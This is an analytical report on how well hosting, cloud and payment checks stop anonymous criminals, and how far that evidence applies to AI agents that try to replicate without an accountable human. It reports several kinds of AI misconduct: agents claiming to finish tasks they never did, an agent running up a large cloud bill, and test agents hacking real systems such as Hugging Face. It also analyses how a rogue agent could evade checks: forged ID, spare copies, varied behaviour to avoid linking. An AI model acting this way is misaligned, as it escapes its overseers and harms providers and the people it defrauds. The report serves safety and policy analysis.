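- Large email providers could have counted the phishing emails that people actually read, which the researchers considered the best measure. They were unlikely to publish it, since it would have exposed the failures of their spam filters.

Cloud providers are in much the same position as the email providers. Microsoft publishes the number of bot sign-ups it blocks but not the number that get through. This may not be dishonest, since blocked sign-ups are much easier to count than missed ones, but publishing only the first number still makes the company look good.

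Even an unbiased count of cybercrime depends on the unit chosen. Moore and Clayton imagine a gang that uses fifty stolen cards to buy a thousand domains from a dozen registrars, then takes money from a hundred accounts, six of which end in a loss. This could be counted as 1,000 crimes or as six. The most important figures for judging payment checks are the fifty cards that worked and the number that failed, which the example leaves out.

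Competition also keeps data private. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a blog post about Moore and Clayton's research, estimated that take-down companies' refusal to share their lists of phishing sites put an extra $326 million a year at risk. Eric Olson, a vice president at the security company Cyveillance, replied in the comments that companies would stop investing in detection if they had to give the sites they found to weaker competitors. His objection to sharing between rivals is reasonable, but it is weaker when applied to researchers, who don't compete for the banks' contracts.

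Police figures depend on what victims report. Victims of online crime seldom go to the police, according to the Council of Europe's *Measuring Cybercrime in Europe*, so these crimes rarely appear in national statistics even though they may make up between a third and more than half of all crime in Europe. Many companies also consider reporting an attack bad for business, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Police forces announce their seizures and arrests but have little reason to announce that a service they closed has come back.

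### Surveys and the cost of cybercrime

Asking victims directly avoids some of these problems, but Florêncio and Herley argued in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that a few answers can determine a survey's result. If 1,000 respondents represent a population of 200 million, each dollar of loss that one of them reports adds $200,000 to the national estimate. A single person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

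Errors in loss surveys don't cancel out, because respondents can't report a loss below zero but can exaggerate without limit. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, two implausible answers among nearly 5,000 respondents would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, tripling it. The agency discarded them, but its published estimates still went from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008.

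Surveys can also overstate the number of victims. If victims are five times as likely to respond as other people, a rare crime will look about five times as common as it is. And if 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent answers, up to half of the reported cases could be false.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that nobody should put any faith in the cybercrime surveys of the time. That seems right for totals of money lost, but too harsh for surveys that count victims, because each respondent can add at most one victim to the count, however exaggerated the answer. General crime surveys also ask about burglary and car theft, so if victims are more eager to respond, that should affect the figures for online and offline crime more evenly.

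Research on costs has used surveys in this more limited way. The British Ministry of Defence requested *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) because people suspected that earlier studies had exaggerated the problem. The paper estimated each type of crime separately and kept losses apart from spending on defence against cybercrime. Several surveys of victims have since confirmed the paper's guess that about half of all property crime had moved online, according to *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019).

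Clayton (2020), who worked on both studies, gives the 2012 costs in round numbers. Tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars per person, older kinds of fraud that had moved online cost tens of dollars, and purely online crime cost about ten cents. Defences cost about $100 per person. The results of the 2019 study were much the same.

These estimates are far below some well-known ones. Treasury & Risk's *What is the real cost of cybercrime?* (2012) describes a press release that put businesses' losses at more than $1 trillion. Researchers who had worked on the underlying report called that figure scientifically unsupportable. An economist at NIST, the American standards agency, argues that other widely cited estimates may be too low. Some rest on the assumption that cybercrime can't cost more than car crashes or petty theft, although an online thief can reach victims anywhere in the world.

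Even an accurate cost estimate would be a poor measure of how porous the checks are. A cost of ten cents per person might mean that the checks stop most criminals, or that many get in but make very little money, as PurpleUrchin did.

### Errors by kind of evidence

The table gives the most likely direction of error when someone uses each kind of evidence to judge how well the checks work.

| Evidence | What it counts | What is missing | Likely error |
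|---|---|---|---|
| Seized business records | Servers sold, prices, lifetimes | Refused sign-ups; firms that police never raided | Sign-up checks look too weak |
| Case reports | Accounts and computing that a criminal obtained | Failed attempts; thefts that nobody noticed | Pass rate looks too high, total abuse too low |
| Network measurements | Addresses or devices visible to the researcher | Hidden devices; which addresses belong to the same device | Either direction |
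| Card fraud statistics | Losses, and fraud that banks stopped | Orders that merchants refused; charges that cardholders overlooked | Either direction |
| Experiments with bots | Attempts and successes | Skilled operators; removal after entry | Either direction |
| Undercover tests | Enquiries and offers | Whether firms detect forgeries; checks after the offer | Either direction |
| Prices of verified accounts | What specialist sellers charge | Checks that no seller can pass; account lifetimes | Checks look too weak |
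| Money mule records | Accounts that banks caught | Accounts that banks missed | Banks' monitoring looks too strong |
| Before-and-after studies | Activity at known services | Customers who moved to unknown services | Takedowns look too effective |
| Providers' counts of blocked attempts | Refusals | Fraudulent accounts that got in | Checks look too strong |
| Surveys of losses | What respondents say they lost | Proof; people who didn't respond | Harm looks too large |

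Cloud and hosting companies could fill the most important gaps by publishing how many sign-ups they receive, how many they refuse at each step, and how long fraudulent accounts stay open. They would also need to check random samples of refused and accepted customers to find the honest people they turned away and the frauds they missed.

Suppose a host receives 10,000 sign-ups in a month, refuses 6,000, and later closes 400 of the other 4,000 for fraud. If every refused sign-up was fraudulent and the host found every fraud it admitted, 400 of 6,400 frauds got in, or about 6%. Now suppose random checks find that only 80% of the refused sign-ups were fraudulent, and that 2% of the 3,600 accounts still open are fraudulent. The host then refused 4,800 frauds and admitted 472, so about 9% got in.

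The host should measure time to removal from the day an account opened, not from the first complaint, and should include accounts that are still open. The simplest way is to take all the accounts opened in one month and report how many of those later identified as fraudulent were still open after a day, a week, a month and three months. This avoids length bias because short-lived accounts count as much as the others. The host would also have to keep checking the remaining accounts at random, or it would repeat the take-down companies' mistake of counting only the fraud they already knew about.

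Outsiders can collect some of this evidence with decoys. *PhishEye* (2016) let criminals break into a web server set up for the purpose and watched hundreds of phishing campaigns, from when the criminals installed and tested their pages until the last visit. It could therefore record campaigns that failed to catch anyone. But a decoy attracts only criminals who break into servers, so it can't replace a provider's records of people who try to rent a server.

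Providers that worry a published pass rate would embarrass them or help attackers could instead give the data to researchers under a confidentiality agreement. Clayton describes an arrangement at Cambridge that already shares cybercrime data with more than 25 research groups, sometimes in real time, and handles the legal paperwork for contributing companies.

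## Tests and incidents involving AI agents

Researchers have had AI agents attempt some of the steps criminals take, mostly in laboratory tests where they can count every failure. These tests avoid many of the biases in records of real crimes, but they measure the agent's skill more than the strength of any real provider's checks.

### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published RepliBench in April 2025. It covers the skills an agent would need for *autonomous replication*, which means making copies of itself and keeping them running without human help. Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, divided these skills into four areas:

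- obtaining money and computing
- copying the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of its developer's systems
- getting copies to run on new machines
- keeping access to those machines for long periods

They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tried them on five models. (AISI's blog post about the work mentions seven models and, in one place, 65 tasks.)

Two of *RepliBench*'s task families resemble the checks at a hosting company. In one, the agent had to sign up for an Amazon cloud account, with simulated email and text-message verification. In the other, it had to produce a fake identity card and a matching selfie that would fool a simple KYC system. According to AISI's *RepliBench* blog post, models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and sending cryptocurrency. They failed the KYC test completely, often submitting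 crude drawings of an identity card. AISI expected much better forgeries soon, because image generators had improved since it ran the test.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. These scores use a measure called *pass@10*, which by its usual definition is the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. A family's score is normally the average over its tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *s*, then

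**pass@10 = 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰**

This score exceeds 50% once *s* exceeds 6.7%, so a model can score above 50% on a task while failing 93% of its attempts. The measure suits someone who needs a single account, because one success is enough. Whether ten tries is a fair allowance depends on the provider, since a host that recognises the same device or card after two failures won't permit another eight.

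### Why passing the parts doesn't prove the whole

According to AISI, a model that can't do all the tasks in RepliBench probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that can do them all might still fail to replicate.

One reason is that errors accumulate. Suppose replication took four steps, and a model had a pass@10 of exactly 50% on each. With ten tries at every step, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. If any failure got it caught, it would have only one try at each step and would succeed about once in 50,000 runs. Each test also starts from conditions the researchers prepared. In a real attempt, an agent that had rented the wrong machine or left a traceable payment would have to continue from that mistake.

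Another reason is that AISI used simulated cloud providers and payment processors wherever it could. This was sensible, since the alternative was to test agents on real companies, but a simulated sign-up page leaves out most of what makes a real one difficult. No bank declines the card, and no abuse desk closes the account a week later. The agent also doesn't face the commercial bot detection and CAPTCHAs that cause agents to fail elsewhere. A high score on the sign-up task therefore shows that the agent can follow the procedure, but it is not an estimate of the pass rate *p* at Amazon.

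Some errors could instead have made the scores too low. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, stop early, or notice that they were in a simulation and refuse to continue. A model that refuses a task in a test may still be able to do it.

Even the modest claim rests on a weak assumption, that an agent has no way around a task it can't do. An agent that can't forge an identity card could rent from a reseller that doesn't ask for one, or find a person to pass the check for it. Black and colleagues themselves thought that human help might make replication possible before models could do every step.

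### Results since April 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave newer results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

That 60% can't be compared with the earlier scores, because it is the average success rate over ten attempts, a much stricter measure than pass@10. A model that succeeds in 60% of its attempts at a task has a pass@10 of 99.99% on that task, assuming the attempts are independent. But a model can average about 60% and still fail some tests every time. One that always passed seven of the eleven tests and never passed the other four would average 64%.

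AISI didn't name the models or give a separate figure for the KYC check. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page, which tracks published scores, went at least 13 months without an update and still listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result as the latest. There is newer evidence for one of the skills. According to the website Live in the Future, Palisade Research reported in May 2026 that AI agents' success rate at copying a working model onto test machines had risen from about 6% to 81% in a year. The closed models in that test copied an openly available model, not themselves.

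The table combines these results with AISI's.

| What the agent has to do | RepliBench, April 2025 | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Rent machines from a cloud provider | Strong, on simulated websites | Still one of the strongest areas in summer 2025 |
| Get money | Some success at persuading simulated people to pay | Also one of the strongest areas in summer 2025 |
| Pass a KYC check | Failed completely | No separate result |
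| Run copies on new machines | Weak | Weak in summer 2025, but 81% in Palisade's test |
| Keep access to the machines | Weak | Still weak in summer 2025 |

The gap at the KYC check matters because that is where a provider tries to find an accountable human. AISI also predicted the fastest change at this step. The failure in early 2025 is now a poor guide to what a current model could forge, and it did not test the live video checks that some firms use.

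Agents do best at renting machines and getting money, but simulations also overstate their ability most in these areas, because real companies and people can be suspicious. *SOCK* (2025), which proposes a new replication test, similarly argues that the earlier experiments gave too little weight to real limits such as the cost of computing. It adds that no standard test covered replication from beginning to end.

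AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score on tests of the ability to replicate wouldn't mean that a model would try to do so without being told to.

### An agent with somebody else's card

AI agents have rented real machines when people gave them access to a cloud account. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which an agent was told to scan a hobbyists' network called DN42. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job, but the agent started five Amazon machines with 48 virtual processors each, and the bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours. The agent's operator had not set a spending limit or required approval for purchases. The operator had to ask the community for donations, and Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

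The bill comes to about $54 an hour for each machine, far more than machines of this size normally cost, so the agent probably ran up other charges too, or Cross's account is incomplete.

The case is useful mainly because the cloud provider was real. Amazon let a program start five large machines that its user hadn't asked for, and, as in the thefts of cloud keys, a budget alert might have come too late. But the operator, not the agent, had passed the sign-up and payment checks, and there was a person to pay the bill. A quota or an enforced spending cap would have worked as well against this agent as against a thief.

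### Agents and stolen credentials

Agents have also gained access to computing through other people's accounts. In a campaign Google investigated, an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and then set up a system of AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, and that they fixed problems and changed IP addresses without an operator.

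Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be more than five a minute. A provider that reviews suspicious logins the next morning would be far too late. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that Google also saw agents at other stages of malicious operations in the second quarter of 2026, so people are apparently handing over more of the work. In this campaign, though, a person made the first intrusion and wrote the agents' instructions, so police would have someone to arrest if they found that person.

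OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that agents it was testing had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and used exposed credentials for accounts at other companies, so they faced no identity check. Anthropic and Meta reported in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Such incidents make the KYC result in RepliBench look less important. An agent with working credentials for somebody's account doesn't need to pass the check, just as the person who stole METR's key didn't. Unlike in the Google campaign, nobody had told the agents in the test incidents to target those outside companies for criminal gain. Even so, a known company was running the models, so each agent had a firm accountable for it.

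### Has any agent done it alone?

No documented AI agent seems to have opened an account, paid for computing and kept it running with no person behind it. The closest thing to an expert statement on this comes from Oliver Sourbut, a co-author of RepliBench, who wrote in October that AI agents had already broken out of their test environments and into other systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical (*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, 2026).

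The answer depends a little on what counts as an agent having no person behind it. Someone could start an agent, give it a cryptocurrency wallet and leave it to pay its own server bills. That would show that an agent can keep a server, but a person would have chosen to launch it and supplied the first money. It would therefore test the payment checks much better than it would test what happens when nobody is responsible.

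The lack of a documented case is decent evidence that agents aren't doing this on a large scale. Thousands of independent agents would need thousands of accounts, and some would surely fail to pay, attract complaints or reuse a card. The lack of a case is much weaker evidence against a handful of agents that avoid attracting attention, because a host that is paid every month has little reason to ask whether the customer is a program. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do.

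As a hypothetical example, if each case had a 10% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, there would be a 59% chance that none of five cases had become public. It would take 22 cases to bring that chance below 10%, or four if each case had a 50% chance of becoming public.

The absence of such cases is even weaker evidence that the checks work. Even if researchers had watched ten serious attempts and all ten had failed, a check that lets through 26% of attempts would stop ten in a row about one time in twenty. Nobody has a count of attempts by agents acting without a person, and the true number may be close to zero. Most agents run on a computer and an account that somebody has already paid for, so they have had little need to look for their own.

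## How far findings about criminals apply to agents without an accountable human

With so little direct evidence about agents, people who want to judge the checks argue from criminals instead. The argument runs as follows:

1. Hosting companies, cloud providers and payment firms fail to stop many anonymous criminals.
2. An agent with no accountable human needs from these companies only what criminals need.
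3. Such an agent would be at least as good as criminals at getting it.
4. So an agent's dependence on these companies is a weak limit on what it can do.

The first step is stronger than the second and third, and it holds as long as "many" doesn't mean "most". MaxiDed's suppliers got servers from 394 hosting companies, but nobody recorded how often companies turned the suppliers away. The step also describes how companies behave now, when a bad customer usually means an unpaid bill or harm to strangers. They might behave differently if they feared something worse.

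### What the agent runs on

Criminals mostly want cheap servers for short periods. MaxiDed's customers paid a median of $35 a month for a virtual server that allowed abuse, and the riskiest leases typically lasted a month. Whether an agent could also manage with a cheap, short-term server depends on where its model runs, because the rest of the agent is an ordinary program that needs very little computing power.

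| Where the model runs | What the agent has to rent or steal | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| At a company that sells access to models | A small server and a model account | The host and the model company |
| On the agent's own machine, using a small model that anyone can download | One machine with a good GPU | The host, or the owner of a hijacked machine |
| On the agent's own machines, using a very large model | Dozens or hundreds of data-centre GPUs | The cloud provider |

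Findings about criminals apply most directly to the first case. The server is the kind criminals rent, and the model account is the kind they already steal or buy from resellers. But the model company processes everything the agent reads and writes, so it has far more information than a host that sees only a spammer's traffic. A reseller hides the customer's identity but not the content of the requests.

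An agent that had escaped with its own large model would need much more. In *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, Wijk roughly estimated that a model of about 10 terabytes would need 20 machines, each with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per GPU per hour, those 160 GPUs would cost $9,600 a day, more than 8,000 times as much as MaxiDed's virtual server.

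Companies usually run such models on machines with very fast links between them, and an agent that needed the same links would be limited to specialised clusters. Wijk estimated whether an ordinary data-centre connection of 1 gigabyte per second would be enough. Each machine holds part of the model and passes about 32 kilobytes to the next machine for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the connection could carry at most about 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk assumed half of that in practice, which would keep the GPUs at roughly 20–25% of their capacity. Wijk thought this would probably work but called it borderline.

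Criminals have occasionally obtained computing on this scale. Charles Parks took $3.5 million worth in about eight months, or about $14,600 a day. The thief who used METR's key took about $28,600 a day in model access. Both cases are exceptional, and neither lasted a year.

Large models may also become less necessary. *Small models, big threats* (2026) draws on benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models to argue that market pressure is making models both smaller and more capable. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI-driven worm can do its computing on the machines it captures, so an agent might not have to rent expensive accelerators at all. The model in that work ran on a single GPU, according to the researchers' overview on cleverhans.

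However, most hijacked devices are TV boxes, cameras and routers, which have no such GPU. A large open model is also hard to hide on somebody else's network because its files take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, while the main file of the WannaCry worm was under 4 megabytes.

This creates a tension between the second and third steps of the argument. An agent running a small model needs little more hardware than criminals do, but it is less capable. With the best available model, it may be more capable than most criminals, but it needs hardware that few of them have held for long. The argument is strongest for a model small enough to run almost anywhere and still good enough to deal with providers. Such models are improving, so the argument is getting stronger, but we can't infer how quickly from the record of human criminals.

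### Papers, prisons and copies

Unlike an agent, a criminal has a face for a video check, a passport, perhaps a bank account, and friends who might lend them another account. Parks used email addresses from companies he ran and could plausibly answer a provider's questions as a businessman. Some criminals also live in countries that won't extradite them.

An agent would have to forge these things, steal them or get help from a person. Getting help seems realistic, because some genuine customers act as money mules by selling their bank accounts, and an agent with money could presumably find sellers too. The lack of papers would therefore hinder an agent rather than stop it, though it would seriously hinder one that starts with nothing. Each helper might also keep the money, talk to the police or stop answering. A gang can threaten a mule who runs off with its money, but an agent would have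 to hire someone to do that.

The protection that some countries give hackers applies only partly to agents. An agent has no nationality, but its servers can be in a country where the authorities ignore foreign complaints. However, a government that tolerates hackers because they attack only foreigners might be less willing to tolerate a program that nobody controls.

The arrest of its two owners ended vDOS, and fear of arrest presumably keeps many people from trying cybercrime at all. Neither applies to an agent, because police can't arrest it, though they can still arrest its human helpers.

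Closing an account can hurt an agent much more than it hurts a criminal. A criminal who loses a server loses some prepaid rent, but an agent that loses the only machine holding its model can't act at all. It therefore needs spare copies, and it has to get past the checks for each machine that holds one. Copying a 10-terabyte model takes under three hours at 1 gigabyte per second, but the new machine has to be available before the agent loses the old one.

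An agent can also work all day and make many attempts at once, but this is less of an advantage because criminals already use software to do the same. PurpleUrchin's software opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Unlike such software, an agent can deal with an unfamiliar form, answer a support email or try something else after a refusal, which used to take a person.

That work also costs money. If an agent spends $75 a day on model fees, the figure Bollinger and colleagues gave for a very active one, and each attempt takes ten minutes, it can make 144 attempts a day at about 52 cents each. A person working eight hours could make 48. The agent's labour is cheap, but its fees pay for computing, the same resource it is trying to obtain.

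Another drawback of running many copies is that they behave alike. In the browser experiments, detectors recognised agents mainly by how they typed and moved the mouse, and Anthropic linked some of its fraudulent accounts through synchronised requests. Twenty copies of one model may share the same habits, unlike twenty people. A provider that learns to recognise those habits can then close all the copies' accounts at once. Copies could deliberately vary their behaviour, but the agents in the browser experiments didn't try to.

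### More attempts and longer stays

The stock formula, live accounts = *r* × *p* × *T*, shows why the same check can have very different results against a person and an agent. If the pass rate (*p*) is 5% and an account lasts 10 days on average (*T*), a person who makes 20 attempts a day (*r*) will have 10 live accounts, while an agent that makes 2,000 will have 1,000.

The cost per account-day is still $4, so the 1,000 accounts cost $4,000 a day. An agent can reduce the $2 if it mostly covers a person's time, but if it is mostly the price of a stolen card, the agent pays the same as anyone else.

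Needing an account for longer has the opposite effect. Suppose the provider is equally likely to close a fraudulent account on any day of its life. The chance that an account lasts at least *D* days is then e^(−*D*/*T*), and the pass rate for accounts that last long enough is

**useful pass rate = p × e^(−D/T)**

With the same numbers as before:

| How long the account must last | Share of attempts that yield one | Attempts needed on average | Cost |
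|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.5% | 22 | $44 |
| 10 days | 1.8% | 54 | $109 |
| 30 days | 0.25% | 402 | $803 |
| 90 days | 0.0006% | 162,000 | $324,000 |

A check that barely affects a spammer could therefore be prohibitive for someone who needs one account for three months. But the last row depends heavily on the assumption that old accounts are as likely to be closed as new ones. If nine accounts in ten instead lasted a single day and the tenth lasted 91 days, the average would still be 10 days, but a 90-day account would take only 200 attempts and cost $400. Providers tend to trust older accounts more, so the true cost is probably nearer to $400. No provider publishes the distribution of account lifetimes needed to confirm this.

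An agent that has split its model over 20 machines needs all of them at once, whereas a botnet operator could lose a few of two million devices without noticing. If each of the agent's machines is on a separate account that lasts 10 days, and a replacement takes a day, each is available 91% of the time. If the closures are independent, all 20 are available at once only 15% of the time, or 52% if accounts last 30 days.

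An agent that needs many machines at once can mostly protect itself from account closures by renting spares. If it needs 20 machines and rents 25, it has enough 98% of the time, even when accounts last only 10 days, and its rental costs rise by 25%. The spares don't help if the provider links the accounts and closes them together, so linking accounts may be more effective against a large model than catching them one by one.

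### Whether enforcement could tighten

All these numbers are based on the assumption that providers will keep behaving as they do now. Some AI researchers debated that assumption in the comments on Charbel-Raphael Segerie's 2024 forum post, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. Segerie warned that an agent able to earn enough to rent its own servers and adapt to attempts to stop it could become like an endemic virus. Segerie gave a 60% chance that this would begin an irreversible, gradual loss of control, and wanted an international treaty to prevent it.

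The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that such agents would live on the fringes of society and spend much of their effort evading people who wanted to shut them down. He argued that to remain important, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing. Ngo thought it would be hard to stop agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing, and that the more work they did, the easier they would be to find.

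The crime record gives good support for Ngo's view. Hosts let some fraud through partly by choice, because stopping it would cost more than it saves, and they would choose differently if a rogue AI were at stake. Company agents were about half as likely to offer sanctioned Russian officials an anonymous company after the invasion of Ukraine. Card networks made most banks drop a counterfeiter's account within a month once brand owners complained. Data-centre GPUs are expensive and have fewer sellers than ordinary servers, so their owners have a reason to notice who is using them. The owners can also reset a hijacked machine.

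A stricter check could be worthwhile even if nearly everyone it flagged were honest. Suppose one new customer in a million is a rogue agent, and a check flags 90% of such agents and 1% of honest customers. For every million sign-ups, the host would flag an average of 0.9 agents and about 10,000 honest people. If it refused them all and lost $20 of profit on each, it would lose about $222,000 per agent stopped. That would be worthwhile for society if an average rogue agent did millions of dollars of damage. But most of the damage would fall on other people, so the host would need a law or the threat of liability to give it enough reason to refuse these customers. It could reduce the cost by asking flagged customers for more proof instead of refusing them.

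Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, doubted that anyone could easily lock down legitimate computing. It would mean controlling who buys or rents machines with eight H100s, and many honest companies use them. Another commenter had rented three such machines a week earlier without any identity check. That is only one case, but 24 data-centre GPUs is a lot for an unverified customer.

Wijk made the most developed case on this side. Private owners already hold large numbers of GPUs, including those in gaming computers, and there is no record of where they are. Agents could also work in separate groups, so that finding one group wouldn't expose the rest. Even if the United States and its allies imposed strict controls, agents would need only a few countries with looser rules. Buyers of anonymous companies could get round strict countries in the same way.

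People might not try very hard to stop autonomous AIs. Another participant put the chance that humanity would hunt them all down at around 60%. One reason it wasn't higher was that the participant knew of no law against an AI running by itself if it otherwise obeys the law. More and more honest customers will also have agents rent machines for them, so being a program is becoming a poor reason for providers to refuse a customer.

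The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Wijk wrote that shutting down every rogue agent "might be quite tough" but that people could certainly limit their scale. Wijk did not claim that the agents would get even 5% of the world's GPUs. Greenblatt accepted that rogue agents would struggle to keep up with AI companies unless those companies slowed down a great deal.

They disagreed about how much a small number of surviving agents would matter. Greenblatt thought capable AIs at large might make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20% less likely to succeed, because the agents could carry on while the companies waited. Ngo answered that a world able to organise such a slowdown could also restrict the agents. That seems right for agents that rent many GPUs in large data centres. It is less convincing for the ones Wijk described, which would use scattered hardware that a slowdown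 of the big companies wouldn't affect.

The debate has since moved from renting computers to hijacking them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, quotes the worm researchers' point that taking one control server offline cannot stop such a worm, and suggests that people may have to release defensive agents of their own. Stricter identity checks would not help, because defenders would have to fix and clean many machines whose owners often don't know anything is wrong. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* points out that agents have so far hacked from centrally provided computing, where somebody can switch them off, but predicts that the first self-replicating AI worm will appear in the wild by July 2027.

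### Getting, keeping and growing

"A weak limit" can mean that an agent could get some compute, that it could keep that compute, or that it could use it to get much more. Evidence from cybercrime supports these claims to very different degrees.

Cybercrime cases are good evidence that an agent without an accountable human could sometimes obtain compute. People using false names have obtained servers, free trials, model access and occasionally large quotas, and an agent that can keep trying after failures needs to succeed only once. A provider could prevent this only by recognising that repeated attempts come from the same source or by using a check that the agent fails every time. A live video check might once have done this, but there is no published rate at which current forgeries pass.

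The evidence is more ambiguous about whether anonymous actors can keep computing power once they have it. At the rate upstream providers removed MaxiDed's address-forging servers, a server would have lasted almost five months if the customer kept renewing, even though these servers were meant for conspicuous attacks. Thefts of expensive computing ended sooner, mostly because someone noticed the bill.

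An agent that earned money and paid its bills would avoid this. The record is missing the criminals who behaved that way, so it offers hardly any evidence on how long such an agent would last.

Growth is harder. Segerie's version of the test is whether an agent can earn the $1 an hour that it pays for a GPU. It would actually have to earn more than that, because providers would keep shutting down some of its copies. Let *g* be what a copy earns in a day and *h* what it costs to run. Starting a new copy takes *c* / *p* on average, including the failed attempts. The number of copies grows only if

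**(g − h) × T > c / p**

The agent can expand only if each copy earns a larger surplus over its lifetime than a new copy costs. Suppose a copy earns $80 a day, costs $75 a day to run and lasts 10 days, and that each attempt to create a copy still costs $2 (*c*) and has a 5% chance of passing (*p*). Each copy then earns a surplus of $50 and a new one costs $40, so the population doubles about every 28 days. If the provider halves the pass rate, a new copy costs $80 and the population halves about every 18 days.

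This differs from the stock formula, in which halving *p* only halves the number of accounts. If an agent has to finance its own growth, a moderately better check can make it shrink instead of grow. Checks that have only been a nuisance to criminals could therefore limit the agent's growth quite strongly, provided its margin is thin.

The margin on honest work would probably be thin. Companies also run AI agents, buy computing more cheaply and don't have to hide, so they would push down the price of anything a rogue agent could sell. Crime pays better in some cases, and stolen computing makes *h* close to zero, but victims complain, which shortens *T*.

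Criminal operations have grown very quickly by hijacking devices. Kimwolf reached about two million in roughly three months without opening an account for any of them. This is the best precedent for an agent that spreads, but what grew was the supply of internet addresses and weak processors. PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts provided about as much computing power as one rack of servers, and quotas stopped most thieves of cloud accounts from getting many GPUs. No known criminal has acquired close to the computing power of a leading AI company.

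Agents might become more capable without growing much in number. *Adaptive agentic worms are here* suggests that a swarm could improve by trying different prompts, tools and shared infrastructure, even if its members' weights never changed. Botnet operators have improved their software under pressure. Kimwolf's operators, for example, began storing the control server's address on a blockchain. But people made those changes, so studies of criminals can't show how fast a swarm would improve without human direction.
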